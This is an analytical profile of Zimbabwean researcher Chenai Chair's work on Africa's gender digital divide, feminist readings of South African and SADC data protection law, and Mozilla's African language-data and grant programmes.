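# Chenai Chair on gender, data and AI governance in Africa

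## Research on women's internet access, 2014 to 2020

Chenai Chair is a Zimbabwean researcher who works on gender, digital rights and artificial intelligence in Africa. She trained in sociology and gender studies and earned a master's in sociology from the University of Cape Town in 2014. By mid-2014 she was an intern at Research ICT Africa, a policy research institute that surveys how Africans use phones and the internet. The Internet Governance Forum (2016) listed her as the institute's researcher and communications manager, and she still worked there in January 2019. In 2020 she was research manager for gender and digital rights at the World Wide Web Foundation. She then worked on AI policy at the Mozilla Foundation, and since 2025 she has directed the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which funds language data for AI.

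Chair's research up to 2020 dealt mostly with the gender digital divide, the difference between men and women in owning devices, getting online and benefiting from being online. Network coverage alone does not close this gap, and mobile broadband now reaches 92% of Africa's population, but only 28% use mobile internet on their own device, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* (2026). Chair has focused much of her career on people who have coverage but use the internet little or not at all.

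### Five businesses in Cape Town

For her first study, the master's thesis *Mobile phones for development* (2014), Chair interviewed five women who ran informal businesses in Cape Town townships: two hairdressers, two sellers of cooked meat and the owner of a shebeen, an informal bar. In *Using mobile phones for business* (2014), an article evidently drawn from the same fieldwork, she wrote that the interviews took place in Khayelitsha and Philippi. She identified four resources a woman needed to profit from a phone: the device, the information she could reach through it, the skills to use it, and the social ties that made it worth using.

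The women with internet-capable phones used Facebook and WhatsApp to advertise and to swap local news. Those with basic phones relied on calls, texts and word of mouth. None of the five women searched online for business information or used mobile money, although they all ran cash businesses in high-crime areas. All were customers of MTN, then one of the most expensive networks, and those who went online did not buy the data bundles that would have saved them money. None kept business records, so Chair could not measure whether the phones raised anyone's income. She concluded that the women's main difficulties were structural and that a phone could not remove them.

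TechCabal's *For sociologist, Chenai Chair, tech isn't just tech*, a later profile based on an interview with her, reports that she also learned from this fieldwork that men often dictated how the women in their households used phones, even phones the women had bought themselves. Throughout her later work, Chair held that social norms govern how people use a device, whoever owns it. It is less certain that her thesis supports this idea, and better evidence for it came in 2017. Chair stressed social context in 2014, but in the abstract and the article she meant the neighbours, customers and suppliers whose trust made a phone useful. Neither mentions men's control of phones, and she described only one of the five women as living with a partner.

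### Subsidised data in four countries

The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and later Chair's employer, commissioned her next large study, *Internet use barriers and user strategies* (2017). In November 2016 Research ICT Africa held 41 focus groups with 409 people: 12 groups in Nigeria, 10 each in Kenya and South Africa, and 9 in Rwanda. Eleven groups were all women, nine were all men and 21 were mixed. The sites ranged from big cities to remote villages, and the participants included established users, new users and people who had never gone online. Researchers in each country analysed their own groups, and Chair wrote the comparison.

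Mozilla was interested in subsidised data, especially zero-rating, in which a mobile operator does not charge for the data used by chosen apps or sites. The best-known example was Free Basics, an app through which Facebook's Internet.org project and local operators offered selected websites free of charge. Supporters hoped it would bring new people online, while critics feared that poor users would be limited to a few sites and mistake them for the whole internet.

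Research ICT Africa put three hypotheses to the test:

- subsidised services form only part of people's data use;
- people do not move beyond subsidised services;
- people who first go online through subsidised services are left with less understanding of the internet.

Chair confirmed the hypothesis that subsidised services are only part of data use. She rejected the hypothesis that people do not move beyond them, because participants did. She gave no clear verdict on the one about understanding. Instead, she wrote that people's circumstances, such as which network had a signal and which one their families used, influenced what they used the internet for more than subsidies did.

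Most of the detailed findings concern how participants saved money on data. A gigabyte of prepaid data then cost between $3.25 in Nigeria and $7.04 in South Africa. Participants bought bundles by the day or for WhatsApp alone, went online after midnight when data was cheaper, shared connections with friends and looked for free Wi-Fi in restaurants and on buses. Many kept several SIM cards to use each operator's promotions, and one Nigerian had nine. Free Basics played a small part. None of the new users said it had brought them online, some rural participants had never heard of it, and people in every country except Rwanda said they distrusted anything free. It did attract some long-standing internet users in Kenya and South Africa, who had switched operators to get it. In rural South Africa, the network with the free content often had a poor signal or none.

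A few focus group participants who moved beyond subsidised services are enough to refute the claim that people never do. But the groups can't show what share of Free Basics users stayed inside the app, because Research ICT Africa did not draw a random sample and chose the sites partly because its researchers could reach them and knew the language. The groups also provide little evidence about how free services affected users' understanding, since Chair reported no comparison between people who began on those services and similar people who paid from the start. Rwandan participants also confused some terms, describing bundles they had paid for as zero-rated. Chair presented the groups as a way to explore what surveys cannot quantify and to find questions for a larger survey.

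The group discussions revealed more about relations between men and women, which a questionnaire easily misses. Rural women reported partners who refused to let them use Facebook, and participants in rural Kenya and South Africa attributed such objections to jealousy or fear of infidelity. In one mixed group in South Africa, a man asked what a married woman could want on WhatsApp. The women replied that the worry went both ways, and one woman from a remote South African village had agreed with her partner that both would stay off social media at night. Chair read these accounts as evidence of patriarchy, meaning men's power over women in the household. The rural testimony supports her, though the agreement suggests that some couples policed each other.

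Lack of time was a separate obstacle. A Kenyan woman explained that a village woman could not sit in an internet café at seven in the evening, when her family expected her at home to cook and look after the cows. Chair concluded that digital policy alone could not give women more time.

Both men and women worried about privacy, more so in and around cities than in the countryside. Participants spoke of fraud, hacked accounts, harassment and relatives who watched what they posted, and some Kenyans also feared the government. The consequences could differ by sex. South African men said they just blocked people who made unwanted advances, whereas one woman had changed her phone number. A Kenyan woman whose brother was a politician had left social media because of harassment. Those who feared what they might see online were mainly women, some of whom stayed away for that reason.

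Cost was a factor in all of these. Some participants had to choose between data and food. One rural Kenyan man could spare 20 shillings a day, about 20 US cents, which he split between Facebook and WhatsApp. Chair recommended providing free Wi-Fi at schools, clinics, libraries and police stations, and releasing unused radio spectrum to rural communities. She expected cheaper access to help women in particular because so many of the poor are women.

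Research ICT Africa has since gathered much more testimony about control within the household through its After Access Gender Study, based on over 1,000 in-depth interviews in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Uganda. The institute presented its findings as *Beyond the Access Gap* at a 2026 workshop of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. They again include husbands controlling access to phones. This makes the pattern hard to dismiss as an accident of a few groups, though in-depth interviews cannot show how common it is.

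### The "digital paradox" and the arithmetic of gaps

In January 2019, Chair presented findings from the After Access surveys to a UN workshop under the title *Understanding gender barriers in internet access and use*. The surveys comprised 28,900 face-to-face interviews in 18 developing countries, with nationally representative samples of people aged 15 to 65 and a margin of error of plus or minus three points. Chair reported a gender gap in internet use of 60% in Rwanda, 50% in Mozambique and 12% in South Africa. South Africa's gap in phone ownership was minus 4%, meaning that women were slightly more likely than men to own a phone.

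The reasons for being offline varied by country. In Kenya, 35% of women and 16% of men did not know what the internet was. In Rwanda, the larger difference was in devices, which 51% of women and 35% of men said they lacked. Men and women in Ghana gave similar answers. In *Understanding the gender gap in the Global South* (2019), Chair and Alison Gillwald, the editor of the institute's policy papers, reported that gaps broadly followed national income, but that some Asian countries had wider gaps than poorer African ones. Because income could not fully explain the gaps, Chair suspected cultural factors. Survey data do not directly reveal these, which is a reason to consider the focus groups as well.

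She concluded from these surveys that inequality can grow as more people connect, which she called the "digital paradox". While few people are online, most are equally excluded. As connection spreads, people with more education and money get more out of it, and the gap between them and everyone else may widen. She argued that because women on average have less education and money, connecting them will not by itself make them equal.

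One table in her slides allows a partial check, although the slides carry no list of the countries behind it. In urban areas 52% of men and 35% of women had ever used the internet; in rural areas the figures were 22% and 12%. The size of the gap depends on the arithmetic:

| | Men | Women | Difference | Difference ÷ men's rate | Difference ÷ women's rate | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
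| Urban | 52% | 35% | 17 points | 33% | 49% | 0.67 |
| Rural | 22% | 12% | 10 points | 45% | 83% | 0.55 |

The gender gap in percentage points is wider in cities, where more people are online, which is consistent with the paradox. But the gap is wider in rural areas by every relative measure, which is evidence against it. The table compares places at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether inequality grows over time.

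Another part of the same table more firmly supports her claim that connection is not enough. Women were much closer to men in owning a mobile phone than in using the internet. In cities, 85% of men and 76% of women owned a phone, a women-to-men ratio of 0.89, but the ratio for internet use was only 0.67. In rural areas, the ratios were 0.82 for phone ownership and 0.55 for internet use.

Organisations calculate gender gaps differently. The Web Foundation divides the difference between the men's and women's rates by the women's rate, and reports how much more likely men are to be online. The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, divides the difference by the men's rate and reports how much less likely women are. ITU divides the women's rate by the men's, so 1 means parity. Chair's 2019 slides give no formula for the country gaps, so Rwanda's 60% gap could mean that women there were 40%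 as likely as men to use the internet, if it is a share of the men's rate, or about 63% as likely, if it is a share of the women's rate.

The Web Foundation defended its choice by arguing, in a summary by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), that an indicator meant to describe the disadvantage women face should take women as its reference. The drawback for readers is that this reference always gives the larger figure when men are ahead, and the figure has no upper limit. If men were three times as likely as women to be online, the gap would be 200% by the Web Foundation's method and 67% by the GSMA's.

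### From access to quality of access

At the Web Foundation, Chair co-led *Women's Rights Online* (2020) with Ingrid Brudvig and Calum Cameron. The study looked beyond who is online. The foundation surveyed almost 10,000 women and men in Colombia, Ghana, Indonesia and Uganda, and also conducted interviews and focus groups. The gender gap in basic access was fairly narrow in every country except Uganda, where men were 43% more likely than women to be online, a gap of about 30% by the GSMA's method.

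The researchers then applied a stricter test called meaningful connectivity. Gilbert (2020) explained in *New report shows digital gender gap in Ghana, Uganda* that a person passes only with regular access, a suitable device, enough data and a fast connection. Under this test, the gender gap rose from 1% to 17% in Colombia and from 5.8% to 14% in Ghana. This is the clearest evidence in Chair's early work that near-equality in access can hide inequality in what people can do with it. The size of the gap in meaningful connectivity depends on where the thresholds are set, and where few people pass, it may be based on a small number of respondents. Only 5% of the Ghanaian women surveyed had a 4G connection.

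Men and women also used the internet differently. Men were 29% more likely than women to comment on political, social or economic issues, and 29% more likely to sell or advertise something. When asked, 54% of women and 47% of men said they would not let companies use any of their data. Chair was also examining this concern in a study of data protection law.

In 2019 Chair had named the cost of devices as the main barrier for Africans who were offline. In 2020, however, the biggest barrier for offline women was not knowing how to use the internet, which 50% of those in rural areas and 45% in cities reported. The two surveys covered different countries, including two outside Africa in the later one, and may have offered different answers to choose from. The After Access survey, for example, counted not knowing what the internet is separately from not knowing how to use it. Cost was still a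 barrier in 2020, and Chair told the Web Foundation in an interview about the report that rural women were 14% more likely than rural men to say that it limited their use.

### The gap since then

Africa's gender gap in basic internet access has narrowed since Chair presented her figures. ITU's *Data show a lack of progress in closing the gender gap* (2025) puts the continent's ratio of women's to men's internet use at 0.78 in 2025, up from 0.70 in 2019. In 2025, 31% of women and 40% of men in Africa used the internet, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population*. ITU (2026) estimates the world ratio for 2026 at 0.94. ITU revises its estimates as new data arrive, and Research ICT Africa once warned that no accurate global data supported the claims made in indices of gender and technology at the time.

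If the trend is right, inequality in basic access in Africa has so far fallen as more people have connected, contrary to the simplest reading of the digital paradox. ITU's ratio does not measure the quality of that access. The GSMA's 2026 figures, which ITWeb (2026) reported, come a little closer to doing so. In sub-Saharan Africa, women are 26% less likely than men to use mobile internet, with a gap of 34% in rural areas and 21% in cities. Only 34% of women in the region own a smartphone.

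## A feminist reading of data protection law, 2019 to 2024

While Chair was still studying internet access, she began to ask what happens to people's data once they are online. As a Mozilla tech policy fellow in 2019/2020, she started My Data Rights, a project on gender, privacy and AI in southern Africa. In *Reframing South Africa's Fourth Industrial Revolution (4thIR) conversation for data rights*, an essay from the fellowship, she observed that the South African government discussed AI mainly in terms of growth, skills and jobs. She cited a recent breach at a large bank, which affected 1.7 million accounts, as a reason to discuss people's control over their data as well. Her main question was what a gender-responsive privacy law would contain, meaning one that accounts for the different situations of women, men and gender-diverse people. She also asked whether African regional texts or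 the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) should guide it.

Chair published her main report, *My Data Rights*, in 2020 and a paper on regional law in 2021. Her chapter *Gendered digital inequalities* appeared in a 2024 book on African data privacy law from Pretoria University Law Press. The chapter reports research she did in 2020, and the latest date she gives for consulting a source is September 2021, so it describes the law as it stood around then, not in 2024.

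### The framework

Chair combined four sets of ideas because she found none of them sufficient alone. Her method drew on data feminism, a set of principles by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein for challenging power in how people collect and use data. These principles led her to count activists' experience as evidence and to question categories that allow only for men and women. She measured laws against the Feminist Principles of the Internet, which activists first drafted in 2014 at an APC meeting in Malaysia. The 17 principles include meaningful consent, anonymity and full control over one's personal data.

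Chair drew on intersectionality, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's idea that inequalities of race, class and gender combine, so a rule that helps some women may fail others. She paired it with the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's four domains of power: the design of laws, how institutions apply them, the norms behind them and how people deal with one another. Redrafting a statute may change only the first. Chair also looked beyond privacy to data justice, which means judging data systems by how they treat the people they affect. By that standard, a bank that keeps every applicant's data secure still does harm if it refuses loans unfairly.

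Control over personal data can conflict with monitoring for gender bias. People with full control over their data can withhold their gender, but an auditor needs to know which applicants are women to check whether a system treats them worse. In the chapter, Chair asks for both without explaining how to reconcile them. She later reviewed Bobina's *Unlocking the power in gender data* (2024), which proposes an Afro-feminist approach to governing such data.

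### Ten experts and 25 activists

For the 2020 study, Chair interviewed ten technical, academic and legal experts and surveyed 25 people who worked on gender and sexual justice. She found the survey participants by snowball sampling, in which early participants refer others. Many worked with LGBTIQ communities, and some with sex workers, disabled people or undocumented migrants. Applying the standard of consent she wanted from the law, she let participants read a draft and withdraw their consent before publication.

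Chair had found very little documentation of AI's harms in Africa, so she described five scenarios to the survey participants and asked how each would play out in South Africa.

| Scenario | Responses from 25 participants |
|---|---|
| Collection of personal data | 24 worried about who has access, 22 about how others would use it, 21 about where it would go for storage and processing |
| Monitoring and targeted advertising | All knew of it; activists worried especially about their location data |
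| Discrimination by algorithms | About half knew of it; 18 were worried; 22 thought it important in South Africa |
| Surveillance cameras and facial recognition | 20 worried about invasion of privacy; 16 saw the cameras' use against crime |
| Exposure of gender identity or sexual orientation | All knew of it; 24 were concerned and wanted to know how to address it |

The counts for the two views on cameras add up to more than 25, so at least 11 participants must have held both. They lived with high levels of gender-based violence and police brutality. Chair reported a fear that cameras in wealthy areas would lead to black people being treated as criminals who did not belong there. One participant said they did not know who analysed the footage or how long it was kept.

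More participants thought discrimination was an important issue than had known about it. The question may partly explain this, since Chair first told them about job adverts that favoured men and a biased hiring tool at Amazon. She also reports figures of 73% and 90% for two other questions. Neither is possible if all 25 participants answered, so some probably skipped those questions.

The participants' comments are more informative than the totals because they identify risks that a general survey might not cover. One participant worked with women seeking abortions and feared exposing them in a society that stigmatises abortion. Chair also heard that women who searched online for abortion services seemed to end up with illegal providers. But the 25 participants were chosen for their work on gender, so their near-unanimity does not show how common these worries are among South Africans.

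### What the laws cover

Chair applied her framework to South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (POPIA) and the Southern African Development Community (SADC) Model Law on Data Protection. POPIA came into full effect in July 2020, with a year's grace for organisations to comply. The Model Law, which ministers adopted in 2012, is a non-binding template for SADC's 16 member states.

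Chair's most serious objection is to section 15(4) of the Model Law, which she examined at length in *Does data protection safeguard against gender-based risks in Southern Africa?* (2021). The Model Law restricts the processing of data about people's sex lives, but section 15(4) exempts organisations whose main purpose is the "evaluation, guidance and treatment" of people whose sexual conduct can qualify as an offence. The exemption applies only if a public body recognises and subsidises the organisation for that purpose.

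The passage Chair quotes is not limited to clinics for sex offenders, though the drafters may have had these in mind. Its reach depends on each country's criminal law. In 2021 she listed Namibia, Eswatini, Malawi, Tanzania and Zimbabwe among the states that criminalised certain sex acts to suppress particular groups. In such a state, a subsidised body that claimed to "treat" gay people could hold records of their sex lives without their consent. Chair saw the same danger for sex workers. She also saw it for people whose intimate images someone else had shared, because obscenity laws can make the victims liable.

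She gave no example of an organisation that had used the clause, and the Model Law has no force until a state adopts its wording, but her reading follows from the text. In the chapter she weakens it by objecting that the Model Law does not define conduct "harmful" to society, because "harmful" does not occur in the passage she quotes. The important word is "offence", which the criminal code defines in these countries.

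The Model Law lists gender as sensitive data, while the EU's GDPR gives special protection to data on sex life and sexual orientation but not gender. Chair credited the Model Law for including gender but objected that it recognises only men and women.

She made a similar complaint about POPIA's pronouns. Section 71, for example, refers to a person as "him, her or it". The "it" is there for companies, which the Act also protects, so the wording accommodates companies but not non-binary people. Non-binary people still have the same rights as anyone else, because the Act covers information about any identifiable living person. The harm is that the wording fails to recognise them, which would be easy to fix, since a parliamentary committee agreed in 2020 to use non-binary language in a cybercrime bill.

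Section 69 of POPIA restricts direct marketing through unsolicited electronic messages. Chair pointed out that it does not cover profiling for targeted advertising, in which companies infer people's interests from their online activity and choose adverts to match. A woman who looks up abortion services therefore has some protection against unwanted texts, but section 69 does not stop adverts based on her search. POPIA also gives her a general right to object to the use of her data, but she can use it only if she knows that someone has profiled her.

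POPIA requires consent to be voluntary, specific and informed, and the Model Law requires it in writing for sensitive data. Chair objected that these definitions assume people are able to refuse. Drawing on feminist accounts of sexual consent, she argued that consent should be mutual and ongoing and should rest on equal power. She gave the example of South Africa's social grants, where people who need a grant have to hand over their data to get it. She also cited the exploitation of recipients' data in the case involving the state's social security agency and its contractor, Cash Paymaster Services.

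The objection is sound, but Chair overstates how much POPIA depends on consent. Her chapter summarises the Act as allowing processing only with consent, but section 11 also allows processing to carry out a contract, meet a legal duty or pursue an organisation's legitimate interests, among other grounds. A grant applicant may therefore never get the chance to refuse. Better consent forms would do little for her compared with strict limits on what the agency and its contractors may do with her data.

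Another gap is that data protection law applies to information about identifiable people. Developers can remove the names from thousands of loan records and train a system on the rest. The system may learn to associate a township with unpaid debts and give a lower score to the next applicant who lives there. It may also infer gender or sexual orientation from details that seem harmless. Chair concluded that data regulation cannot account for the problems AI raises. This is largely true of training data and of harm to whole groups, but too sweeping for individual decisions. When a system scores a named applicant, it processes her personal information, and POPIA applies again. Access Now's *Strengthening data protection in Africa* (2024) takes a more positive view than Chair, presenting data protection laws as a way to hold automated decision systems to account.

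### A refused loan

*Navigating the Intersection of AI, Data Protection, and Gender in Africa*, a post by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, reports that a South African bank refused a Black woman entrepreneur a loan because of an AI system. The story probably goes back to Naadiya Moosajee's 2019 opinion piece, *Fix AI's Racist, Sexist Bias*, which the Aspen Institute also carries. Moosajee writes that banks turned down her education technology company despite its collateral and healthy finances, but she does not say that an algorithm made the decision. She feared that banks would train AI on records like hers. Actuaries had examined thousands of loans from one bank, FNB, and found that 94% of those above 150,000 rand went to white South Africans. A system trained on such records could learn to favour white borrowers.

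Suppose that an algorithm did refuse her. Section 71 of POPIA bars decisions that substantially affect a person and rest solely on automated profiling, and it names creditworthiness as an example. It makes an exception for decisions connected with a contract. The bank would have had no further duty under this exception if it had granted her request, but because it refused, it must let her make representations and tell her enough about the "underlying logic" of the processing to do so. The bank could instead rely on a law or industry code that sets out its own safeguards.

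If a loan officer approves the algorithm's refusal with a click, the bank can argue that this protection does not apply because the decision was not solely automated. Novazi (2025), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA*, warned of this loophole and contrasted it with European guidelines, which require the human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, but that ruling does not bind South African courts.

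Section 71 also does not guarantee the applicant a fresh decision or, as Novazi pointed out, an explicit right to an explanation. Information about her own application cannot show whether the bank refuses Black women more often than white men with similar finances. She would need results for many applicants, which section 71 does not oblige the bank to release.

South African law also forbids unfair discrimination, so the applicant has some protection beyond POPIA. Moosajee mentioned a lending case against FNB that was on its way to the Equality Court. But a discrimination claim needs evidence, and of Chair's proposals, audits and transparency reports would help this applicant much more than new pronouns.

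### Her recommendations and the evidence for them

Chair recommended that organisations assess how a data system will affect women and gender minorities, audit it for bias and explain automated decisions, especially in finance. Those who collect data would be responsible for explaining what they do with it. The Mozilla Foundation's summary of the 2020 paper also lists recommendations for registers of AI systems, new oversight bodies and test cases in court. Civil society groups would help draft the rules and inform the public, with enough funding of their own to stay independent of the technical community. She proposed that the Model Law start from the Yogyakarta Principles, in which experts set out how human rights law applies to sexual orientation and gender identity.

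By her own account, most of the harms she catalogued came from Europe and America, including airport body scanners that single out unusual bodies, deepfake pornography and job adverts that favour men. These cases show what such systems can do, but not how often South African banks or employers cause similar harms. Her survey doesn't measure this either, because participants mostly judged hypothetical cases. The missing evidence is a good reason for registers, audits and research, which would supply it, but a weaker reason for detailed new prohibitions. *Beneficial Visibility*, a later study that cites her work, provides some of this research by examining women's experiences of South Africa's increasingly digital social protection system.

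Chair wrote two essays on AI and data for GenderIT, a feminist technology site. Her author page there, *Chenai Chair*, summarises one of them as an argument that a feminist approach to AI research is "the only way". This is too strong, because Novazi reached two similar recommendations, independent audits and an explicit right to explanation, by comparing legal texts. Section 15(4) is better evidence for Chair's approach. Nearly nine years after ministers adopted the Model Law, she could find no earlier analysis of it from a gender perspective.

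### Common rules or local ones

Most of Chair's proposals keep rights general and bring gender into assessments, audits and enforcement. This largely avoids the objection that a statute which lists identities will leave some out. A defender of gender-neutral law could also argue that general rules protect everyone. Section 71 supports this up to a point, since it covers a refused applicant of any gender. Chair answers that people do not start equal. A right to make representations is of little use to someone who cannot follow the explanation or does not know that an algorithm was involved.

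She also criticised harmonisation, the effort to make countries' data laws alike. She argued that copying the GDPR assumes people everywhere have the same privacy concerns. In a podcast episode, Civic Tech in Africa's *A feminist approach to data privacy*, she called for laws that suit their context and centre on communities. There are strong practical reasons to harmonise. Europe is Africa's largest trading partner, and companies that handle Europeans' data must meet the GDPR's requirements. Common rules also make it easier to move data across African borders, which is one aim of the African Union's February 2022 data policy framework, according to Digital Watch's *African Union (AU) Data Policy Framework*.

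Her own material complicates this position, because she reported that the wording of section 15(4) came out of regional consultations and negotiations. Local drafting therefore does not guarantee protection for minorities. She would correct the wording using international standards, including the Yogyakarta Principles and the guidance of a UN special rapporteur. A common minimum standard that protects sexual minorities, with room for national additions, would serve her aims better than leaving each law to its government, since some of those governments prosecute the people she wants to protect.

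### Feminists in four countries

Chair returned to consent with Tinatswe Mhaka, a Zimbabwean lawyer, in *Where My Data At?* (2022). They surveyed 64 self-identified African feminists from 14 countries, some of whom lived in Britain or the United States. They then worked for two weeks with ten feminists from Malawi, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe, who kept a diary of a day online, searched for their own data and discussed how to resist its misuse. Chair and Mhaka had wanted four people from each country so they could compare countries, but some dropped out.

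In the survey, 70% of respondents called control over their information a significant aspect of privacy. Respondents were most aware of online gender-based violence that uses personal data, at 86%, and least aware of discrimination in access to services such as health care, at 56%. One participant described agreeing to a platform's terms as "consent by force", because there was no real way to opt out. Many participants relied on the same platforms for work and activism. Another participant had seen a chat group circulate a picture of an LGBTQIA person to show hatred, and had decided that self-censorship was safest.

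These actual experiences support Chair's view that people often cannot refuse, but they support her concerns about AI less directly. The participants were feminists who had agreed to spend time on the subject, and the harms they described came mostly from other people and from platforms' handling of data. None of the accounts in the report involves an automated system refusing someone a loan, a job or a service.

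Chair and Mhaka also read the privacy policy of Zambia's national broadcaster. It gave European residents the right to see, correct and delete their data but left unclear whether Zambians had the same right. This illustrates Chair's complaint that African institutions look to European rules before local needs. The two called for an African Feminist Data Manifesto, a network of feminists working on different causes, and awareness campaigns for people with varying knowledge of digital rights. They also wanted records, in people's own languages, of the harms and opportunities for women and gender minorities. They discussed the subject for a wider audience in an episode of Mhaka's podcast, The Feminist Bar's *Where My Data At?* (2022).

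### The law since then

When POPIA's grace period ended in mid-2021, South Africa's Information Regulator gained the enforcement powers that one of Chair's survey participants had complained it lacked. Section 71 is still unclear. In 2025, Novazi treated it as an open question whether the section prohibits automated decisions or only lets people object to them.

The African Union's treaty on cyber security and personal data, known as the Malabo Convention, had only eight ratifications when Chair counted them. Mauritania became the fifteenth state to ratify it, and the treaty came into force in June 2023. It binds only the states that ratify it, and South Africa had not ratified it when CIPIT discussed it. In August 2024 South Africa's communications department published a framework for a national AI policy, whose pillars include fairness and reducing bias. The framework is a policy document,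 so it gives a refused loan applicant no right she could enforce.

National data protection laws have spread faster. In 2021, Chair counted seven SADC countries with such a law, though one country's law covered only the public sector. The Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA) counted at least 12 in 2023. The Model Law remains unenforceable, so the danger Chair saw in section 15(4) now depends on whether the drafters of these national laws copied that section.

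## Trustworthy AI and gender-aware policy at Mozilla, 2021 to 2024

Chair wrote her critique of data protection law as a Mozilla fellow working on her own project. In 2021 she joined Mozilla's staff. The Gates Foundation, the German development agency GIZ and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office put $3.4 million into Common Voice, Mozilla's open collection of recorded speech. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Common Voice Receives $3.4 Million Investment to Democratize and Diversify Voice*, the money would help Mozilla hire several people, including Chair as special advisor on Africa.

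By April 2023 she was a senior program officer, a title she still held in April 2024. According to her Mozilla author page, *Chenai Chair*, she led Common Voice's work on African languages, with a focus on East Africa, and coordinated the Africa Innovation Mradi, Mozilla's programme for Eastern and Southern Africa ("mradi" is Kiswahili for "project"). Africa IGF's *Alice Munyua* lists Munyua, of the Mozilla Corporation, as the Mradi's director, and Civic Tech Africa's *Roselyn Odoyo* describes Odoyo as in charge of its grant-making. Because they shared responsibility for the programme, it is hard to say how much of it was Chair's work. It is unclear when she left Mozilla, but she told TechCabal that she took nine months off before her next job.

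### The framework and the grants

The Mozilla Foundation's *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (2020) warned that only a handful of companies had the resources to build AI and that developers often collected people's data invasively. The foundation took the term "trustworthy AI" from the European Union's expert group on AI and defines it as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust". Its definition of AI covers everything from simple automation to machine learning, as well as the people who maintain these systems.

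The Mozilla Foundation's framework has two principles, agency and accountability. Agency means that developers design AI from the start with people's control, privacy and well-being in mind. Accountability means that companies answer for systems that discriminate, abuse data or make people unsafe. *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, the 2024 update, kept both principles. Unlike the statutes Chair had studied, the framework is not legally binding, so Mozilla had to promote it through grants, research, training and events.

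Techweez (2022) reported the first large round of grants, for Kiswahili voice projects. The In Real Life Fund followed, for non-profits working on technology and social justice. Mozilla Foundation's *Grant Making* lists its recipients. The Mozilla Corporation ran a separate competition, which Kirwa (2023) covered in *6 Kenyan innovators bag Sh13m through Africa Mradi challenge*. The last round paid for research, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Announces Seven Africa Mradi Research Grantees* (2024).

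| Round | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Kiswahili voice projects, August 2022 | 8 in Kenya, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | $50,000 each |
| In Real Life Fund, 2023 | 12 in six countries | $15,000, $25,000 or $50,000 each |
| Innovation challenge, July 2023 | 6 in Kenya | 13 million shillings in all, roughly $90,000 |
| Research grants, January 2024 | 7 in four countries | Just over $60,000 in all |

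These rounds total between $0.7 million and $1.2 million. This excludes some of Mozilla's African spending, such as awards for media projects and university teaching. Even so, the total is small compared with the $75 million the Mozilla Foundation reported for five years of trustworthy AI grants worldwide.

Much of the money went to projects that had little to do with AI. Of the 12 In Real Life projects, only Electric South's workshops for artists mention AI in their descriptions. The others include offline learning for Kenyan children, a guide to election candidates and a WhatsApp chatbot that offers mental health support to young LGBTQI+ people. Chair sat on the seven-member selection panel, which included four people from outside Mozilla. Odoyo conceded in Mozilla Foundation's *Reflections on Africa Mradi's Intersectional Grantmaking* that the wide call had drawn some projects that did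 not fit, and called the exclusion of businesses a gap worth exploring.

The research grants were much closer to the subject. All seven dealt with AI or algorithms, and most also dealt with gender. One researcher studied biased data in Zambian maternal care, and another studied the automation of social security in South Africa, where Chair had raised the problem of consent. However, the grants averaged only about $9,000 and funded small studies.

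### How Common Voice works

Common Voice exists because developers need many hours of recorded speech, matched to text, to train a system that recognises a language. Large companies keep most such data to themselves. Krewer, a consultant working for GIZ, described the alternative in *Creating community-driven datasets* (2023), drawing on interviews with staff and volunteers. Chair was one of his interviewees and also reviewed the text. The process runs as follows:

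1. Volunteers translate the website and its instructions into their language.
2. They gather sentences free of copyright, from public-domain texts, donated archives or writing competitions, and check them for errors.
3. Volunteers read the sentences aloud, and the website records each one as a short clip.
4. Other volunteers listen to the clips and accept or reject them.
5. Mozilla publishes the collection under a licence called CC0, which lets anyone use it for any purpose without paying.

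The work is tedious, and quality varies. Early in the Kinyarwanda collection in Rwanda, checkers rejected more than half of the recordings because of background noise, poor microphones or misuse of the record button. Organisers learned to hold small events with training, and a Rwandan start-up, Digital Umuganda, found volunteers through the country's custom of monthly community work. By March 2023 the collections held more than 2,400 hours in Kinyarwanda, 900 in Kiswahili and 550 in Luganda, a language of Uganda.

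Krewer estimated that a general system of near-human quality needs 2,000 hours of checked recordings from at least 1,000 speakers, though some languages and uses need less. The Kiswahili collection has enough speakers, with 1,518, but volunteers have checked only 392 of its 1,064 hours, about a fifth of Krewer's target, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026). Krewer had noticed that people preferred recording to checking.

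### Women's voices

A speech recognition system learns by reducing its total error across all the recordings in its training data. If most of those recordings come from men, errors on women's voices, which are higher-pitched on average, add little to the total, so the system can perform well in training and still work badly for women. Krewer found that the usual contributors were young, urban men comfortable with technology. The gender digital divide Chair had measured can carry over into AI because women with less access to devices and data record fewer clips, and the resulting product may recognize their speech less accurately.

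Mozilla responded with a Gender Action Plan for the Kiswahili collection, which Rebecca Ryakitimbo, a Mozilla fellow from Tanzania, wrote with help from Chair and three colleagues. According to the Mozilla Foundation, the plan's four objectives were a gender-inclusive community of contributors, diverse data, diverse models and diverse uses. Mozilla planned workshops for women and a "feminist write-a-thon" to produce sentences. Organisers also recruited women to bring in other women and held recording events aimed at them. In 2023, the Mozilla Foundation announced an essay contest about outstanding women (*Common Voice Announces Wanawake Mashujaa Writing Competition for International Women's Day*). Contests like this change what volunteers read aloud, but they improve the balance of voices only if women also do the reading.

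That balance now looks fairly good in Kiswahili. In Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, women account for 37% of clips and men for 34%, while the other 29% have no stated gender, so women's share could be anywhere from 37% to 66%. These figures count clips rather than speakers, and speakers average nearly 490 clips each, so a few very active women could account for a large part of the total. Without figures from before the plan, it is also impossible to tell how much the plan contributed. A better test would be to compare the word error rate, the share of words a system gets wrong, for women and men.

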